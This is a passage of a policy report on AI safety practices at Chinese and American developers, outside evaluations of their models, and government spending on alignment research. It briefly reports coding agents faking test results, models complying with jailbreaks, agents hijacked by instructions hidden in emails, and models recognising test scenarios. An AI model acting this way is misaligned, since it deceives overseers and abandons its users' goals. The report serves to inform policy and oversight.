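Alibaba may have had a commercial reason too, since a company can charge for access to a model that nobody can download. DeepSeek's step is most clearly about loss of control. The company has also worked on reducing reward hacking by AI agents, according to Wagner and Lindblad. This is alignment research, but it pays for itself, because customers will not keep using a coding agent that fakes its test results. It is therefore weaker evidence that DeepSeek would fund alignment work that brought no sales.

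ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) mainly describes work on collecting, generating and cleaning training data. Clean data can prevent some misalignment, as the fuel-truck example shows, but having "safety" in its name doesn't mean the department tests for misalignment.

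### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. With one common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

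DeepSeek's models were also easier to hijack. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Hijacking is closer to misalignment than jailbreaking is, because the agent abandons its user's objective.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the results. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when he announced the evaluation that it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluators also measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, which matters politically but has little to do with loss of control. The jailbreaking scores are more trustworthy than Lutnick's summary because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat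 the tests.

By 2026 the results were less one-sided. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however strong.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American evaluators tested the model's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the UK AI Security Institute, which had opened in 2023. A former American diplomat complained in Just Security that the AI policy community had scrutinised American models and given China "a free pass". If that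 is right, outside evaluators are partly responsible for the shortage of independent tests of Chinese models.

Chinese evaluators have examined loss of control more directly. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 American and Chinese developers and tracks risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control (*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform*). In its report for early 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Concordia AI helped write the 2025 framework, so it has a reason to want developers to take these risks seriously, but it applies the same tests to companies in both countries.

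CAICT also tests models, although it leads an alliance that many of their developers belong to. In a July 2025 assessment of AI for coding, it rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk and two as high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT had little reason to flatter its members, since a benchmark that every model passed wouldn't be credible, and the 11 poor ratings suggest that it didn't. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026.

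An older CAICT test shows how concern about content can interfere with alignment. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote out before answering, and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". If regulators penalised companies for such passages, developers might train models to hide their reasoning, the same harm that CNAS fears from government buyers.

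Chinese models are also becoming harder to test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months they went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its test scenario was probably fictional. DeepSeek had assessed the same model for its ability to escape control, and even a reassuring result would leave doubt about how the model behaves outside a test.

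The table brings together the evidence on the five companies. The July safety index did not cover Moonshot or Tencent.

| Company | Published safety framework, July 2026 | Recent precautions | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | No | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks | Vetted security partners; CAISI; CAICT |
| Alibaba | No | New guardrails; strongest version kept closed | CAICT |
| DeepSeek | No | Work against reward hacking | Commissioned a test for loss of control; CAISI; CAICT |
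| Moonshot | Not assessed | Reduced hacking ability | British and American institutes |
| Tencent | Not assessed | Limited hacking data; 81-page system card | Evaluations in the system card |

Most of these precautions address misuse, especially hacking. Companies can measure hacking ability with existing benchmarks, and officials already worry about attacks on Chinese infrastructure. Misalignment is harder to measure and has not yet caused a comparable public scandal in China.

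### The same tests for American companies

For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, with letter grades as in American schools. The table shows the American and Chinese companies, counting Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
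|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since Meta and xAI average only 0.99. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, such as unsafe answers and poor privacy. The gap is widest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside evaluation before release. All three Chinese companies failed it. No company did well on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling very advanced AI.

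The index is not neutral. The Future of Life Institute also published the proposed ban on superintelligence, and the index's method rewards companies that publish a lot. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, but the others work in the West. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That probably does not fully explain their scores, because Zhipu did answer and scored almost the same as Alibaba. The evidence also predates the precautions that Chinese companies began taking in August, so a new index might show a smaller gap.

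American companies have promised more than Chinese companies, but they have also retracted more. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Most Chinese companies never made such a pledge. An American company with a weakened framework still tells outsiders more about its plans than a Chinese company with none, but neither is committed to pausing on its own.

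Outsiders also know more about failures inside American companies because staff talk about them. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu and urged Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish their whistleblowing policies. The lack of similar stories from China is therefore weak evidence that its companies have fewer problems.

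### Why the gap might exist

Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power limits their testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says several people at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai complained that American restrictions on chip sales leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Lawfare contributors heard the same complaint about chips from almost every AI researcher they met in China. If a thorough set of tests occupied 1,000 chips for two weeks, a company with 100,000 chips would give up 1 percent of its computing power during that time, while one with 10,000 would give up 10 percent. The alignment tax would then be ten times as heavy for the smaller company.

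But the people who make this argument would benefit if the US government lifted the restrictions, and a shortage of chips explains only some of the gap. A company needs almost no computing power to publish a safety framework, name the person who can stop a release, or set up a channel for whistleblowers.

Another possible reason is that Chinese models were too weak to need such care. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3 was about six months behind in July. The timing fits this explanation, because Zhipu delayed a release once its model became good at hacking, a month before the American warnings of September. However, weakness hardly excuses a missing safety framework in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first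 frameworks in 2023, when their models were much weaker than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's are now.

Releasing a model's weights changes which precautions make sense. Anthropic can watch how customers use its models, block suspicious accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. A company that has released a model's weights can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, as Tencent did in part, is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the knowledge back in. Because a company can't correct misalignment in those copies, it has more reason to test for it before release, so open weights cannot justify publishing so few results at launch.

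Chinese companies may also be doing safety work that foreigners don't see. Industry insiders told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens (The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026)). Cultural context could explain why a Chinese model refuses different questions than a Western one, but it is less relevant to a model that deceives its operator, which would be a fault in any country. Companies do give regulators test results when they register a chatbot, and they may report more in private. If so, the Chinese state could be more careful than it looks, but its rivals could not tell.

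A simpler explanation, from the Asia Society's visitors, is that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, and regulators still concentrate on content and information security instead of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute criticises Chinese companies for deferring to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity". On this account, the gap in testing for misalignment largely reflects what officials have asked for. They may soon ask for more, since Thorbecke reports that they have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If that law made companies test for deception and loss of control before release, most would probably comply quickly, as they did when the state required them to test for forbidden content.

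## How much do governments spend on alignment?

A government's spending on research to keep AI under control is better evidence of its concern than its speeches, because it could have spent that money on something else, such as drones. But few budgets list alignment spending separately. Most of the relevant money goes to institutes that test models for many kinds of danger, and some goes to defences against people who misuse AI. Counting all of it as alignment spending would make governments look more careful than they are.

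### Britain

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and has recruited over 100 technical staff. The technology ministry's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2 percent, the last £60 million would buy about 6 percent less than the first £60 million.

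In October 2026 the UK government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The increase is some evidence that alarming incidents lead governments to spend more. However, HM Treasury says in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the money is for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not set aside a share for alignment or say how many years the money must last.

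The same package included £295 million for defences against biological threats and hackers, about two and a half times AISI's share. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the whole budget had more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, so AISI received at most 17 percent of that sum.

Britain's clearest spending on alignment is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each. In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.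 In another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

Some of the programme's £27 million is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer, but a later notice in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the same average would have added about £18 million, though some of them may not have deserved a grant. Still, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said when the programme began that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports.

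### The United States

CAISI, the American centre that evaluated DeepSeek's models, is much smaller than AISI. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave its parent body, NIST, at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the provision that allows "up to" $10 million of this for CAISI. At October's exchange rate, AISI's £60 million is worth about $80 million, eight times CAISI's maximum. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends around 60 times as much relative to its economy.

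The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 percent. According to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), the increase is meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI could still test for misalignment, since foreign customers want reliable products, but that is not a priority in the request.

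Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Two American agencies fund military and intelligence research that overlaps with alignment. One is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its In the Moment programme measures how closely an algorithm's decisions in medical emergencies match those of trusted human experts, and its AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will work. The other is IARPA, which does similar work for the intelligence agencies and started TrojAI in 2019 to detect hidden triggers in models. DARPA publishes no total for alignment,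 and IARPA's budget is secret. Much of their work concerns robustness or sabotage, so even a complete total would be hard to interpret as a measure of alignment spending.

In July 2025 the White House recommended a new DARPA programme on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings, without specifying a budget. It also ordered assurance research in NSPM-11 without allocating money for it. In 2023 the civilian National Science Foundation and philanthropic partners announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems.

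### China and other governments

The Chinese state's spending on alignment is not publicly known. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does not publish the cost of its tests for deception and self-copying, and Chinese companies' own research would not appear in a state budget. The lack of a figure prevents a fair comparison with Britain, but it is not evidence that the Chinese state spends nothing.

Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the risks of AI models, including loss of control. The Commission also pays its own AI staff and funds research on trustworthy AI.

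The table lists the three purposes separately. Adding its rows together would count some money twice, because AISI pays for some of its grants out of its ordinary budget.

| Main purpose | Programme or body | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment Project (Britain and partners) | First round, launched 2025 | £27m, partly private |
| Alignment and other safety research | National Science Foundation (US) and partners | 2023 | $10.9m, partly private |
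| Evaluation, with some alignment research | AISI (Britain) | 2025/26 | £66m |
| Evaluation, with some alignment research | AISI (Britain) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period |
| Evaluation | CAISI (US) | 2026 | Up to $10m |
| Evaluation | CAISI (US) | 2027 | $28m requested |
| Evaluation and safety research | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024/25 to 2028/29 | C$50m |
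| Evaluation | European Commission contracts | Offered 2025 | About €9m |
| General AI security | Biological and cyber defences (Britain) | Announced 2026 | £295m |

### Compared with military AI and computing

In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament, or about £800 million a year over five years. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems.

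On the civilian side, the British government's 2025 spending review provided up to £750 million for a supercomputer, according to WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The national research funder, UKRI, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Canada's 2024 budget included C$2 billion for AI computing.

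| Comparison | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: military autonomous systems to AISI, yearly | £800m ÷ £60m | 13 to 1 |
| Britain: military autonomous systems to the Alignment Project, in total | £4bn ÷ £27m | 148 to 1 |
| Britain: supercomputer to AISI's planned budget, four years | £750m ÷ £240m | 3 to 1 |
| Britain: UKRI's AI funding to AISI's planned budget, four years | £1.6bn ÷ £240m | 7 to 1 |
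| United States: military autonomy to CAISI, 2026 | $13.4bn ÷ $10m | 1,340 to 1 |
| United States: military autonomy to all of NIST's AI work, 2026 | $13.4bn ÷ $55m | 244 to 1 |
| Canada: AI computing to the safety institute, five years | C$2bn ÷ C$50m | 40 to 1 |

If AISI spends the extra £120 million within the same four years, the three ratios that use its budget fall by a third. The gap is also wide for American civilian science. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 179 times the 2027 budget request for CAISI, though the yearly ratio is smaller if the pledge covers several years.

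CSET estimated from contracts signed in 2020 that the Chinese army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but there is no figure for Chinese spending on alignment to compare it with.

### What the ratios leave out

Military budgets pay for a lot of hardware. Of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft, which would be expensive even if their software were free. The remaining $4 billion is still 400 times CAISI's budget. But alignment research mainly needs people and computing time, so there is no reason to expect it to cost as much as a fleet of drones. If a few hundred good researchers could solve the problem, spending 100 times as much on military AI as on alignment might be sensible.

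Because some spending is secret, the share of government AI spending that goes to alignment could be higher or lower than public budgets show. American intelligence agencies, civilian and military, requested about $115 billion for 2026. If they spent a thousandth of that on alignment, they would spend $115 million, more than eleven times CAISI's budget. But they may also spend far more than $115 million on secret AI for spying and hacking.

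Some of the alignment tax is also paid from other budgets. When the Pentagon tests a targeting system, the cost normally appears in that system's budget, and the time lost to delays doesn't appear in any budget. AI companies pay for most of the safety training of the models that governments buy, and recover some of that cost through their prices. A state could therefore have a small alignment budget and still insist on well-aligned systems, although Hegseth's buying criteria don't require them.

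The Alignment Project's applications suggest that another million would buy worthwhile research, at least in Britain. In the United States, the sums are so small that cost can hardly be the obstacle. One percent of the Pentagon's autonomy request would be $134 million, enough to run CAISI at its 2026 budget for 13 years.

### The free-rider problem

A published alignment method can help every developer in the world, including those who paid nothing for it. This can create what economists call a free-rider problem. Suppose a $500 million research programme would spare each of five states an expected loss of $300 million. The total benefit would be $1.5 billion, but no state would gain enough to justify funding the programme alone. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $100 million and gain $200 million on net. But each would gain more if the other four paid, so the research may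 never happen.

The Alignment Project partly solves the free-rider problem by collecting money from several governments and companies. A state with a great deal to lose also has good reason to pay for alignment research even if every other country uses the results for free. If a loss of control would cost the United States $1 trillion, a $500 million programme that lowered the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would save the country $1 billion on average, twice what the programme cost.

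Rivalry adds a second difficulty, because a state may not want to help its competitor. The race model can estimate what sharing would cost. Let a be the alignment tax that the leader pays for each unit of safety, and b the follower's. The follower then stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ (as − Δ)/b.

With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a tax of 1 for both states, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If research produces a method that halves the tax and both states have it, the risk falls to 20 percent. If only the leader has it, the risk falls to zero, because the follower can no longer overtake without taking a risk it finds worse than losing. A state sure of its lead therefore has some reason to keep its methods secret.

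In that model, though, only the winner can cause a disaster. Sharing looks much better if any careless programme can cause one. In the earlier example of nine careful programmes and one careless one, halving the risk from each careful programme would lower the total risk only from about 27 to 24 percent. Publishing a method that halves the careless programme's risk would lower the total to about 18 percent. Once the careful programmes have done the research, they can publish it at almost no extra cost.

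Sharing an alignment method only helps if careless programmes use it, and a project in a hurry may ignore anything that slows it down. Research that makes alignment faster and cheaper is therefore more valuable to share than research that makes it more thorough but slower and more expensive. Sharing can also strengthen a rival's army, since a drone that reliably pursues its operators' objectives is both safer and more effective as a weapon. Methods for detecting deception may be easier to share than methods for making a model follow orders.

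### Official positions on sharing

Governments support sharing safety research in principle. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The network of government AI institutes that formed a year later did not include China.

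Britain's AI minister said in October 2026 that "these challenges cannot be addressed by a single country alone" (Narayan, 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). AISI has a narrower stated policy of sharing its findings with allies, although rivals can also read anything it publishes. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for countries to share information about threats, which would help them respond to a dangerous model but need not include methods for aligning one.

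Scientists have drawn up a common research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes ways to assess the risk of loss of control and to verify that a system works as specified. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and incidents but have announced no exchange of alignment methods. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research makes even informal sharing harder.

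The United States has shared safety technology with a nuclear rival. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, publicly described the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but withheld the design of the locks. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese laboratory would have similar doubts about alignment software from the Pentagon. It would have less reason to distrust a published method, because its own engineers could write the code and test it.
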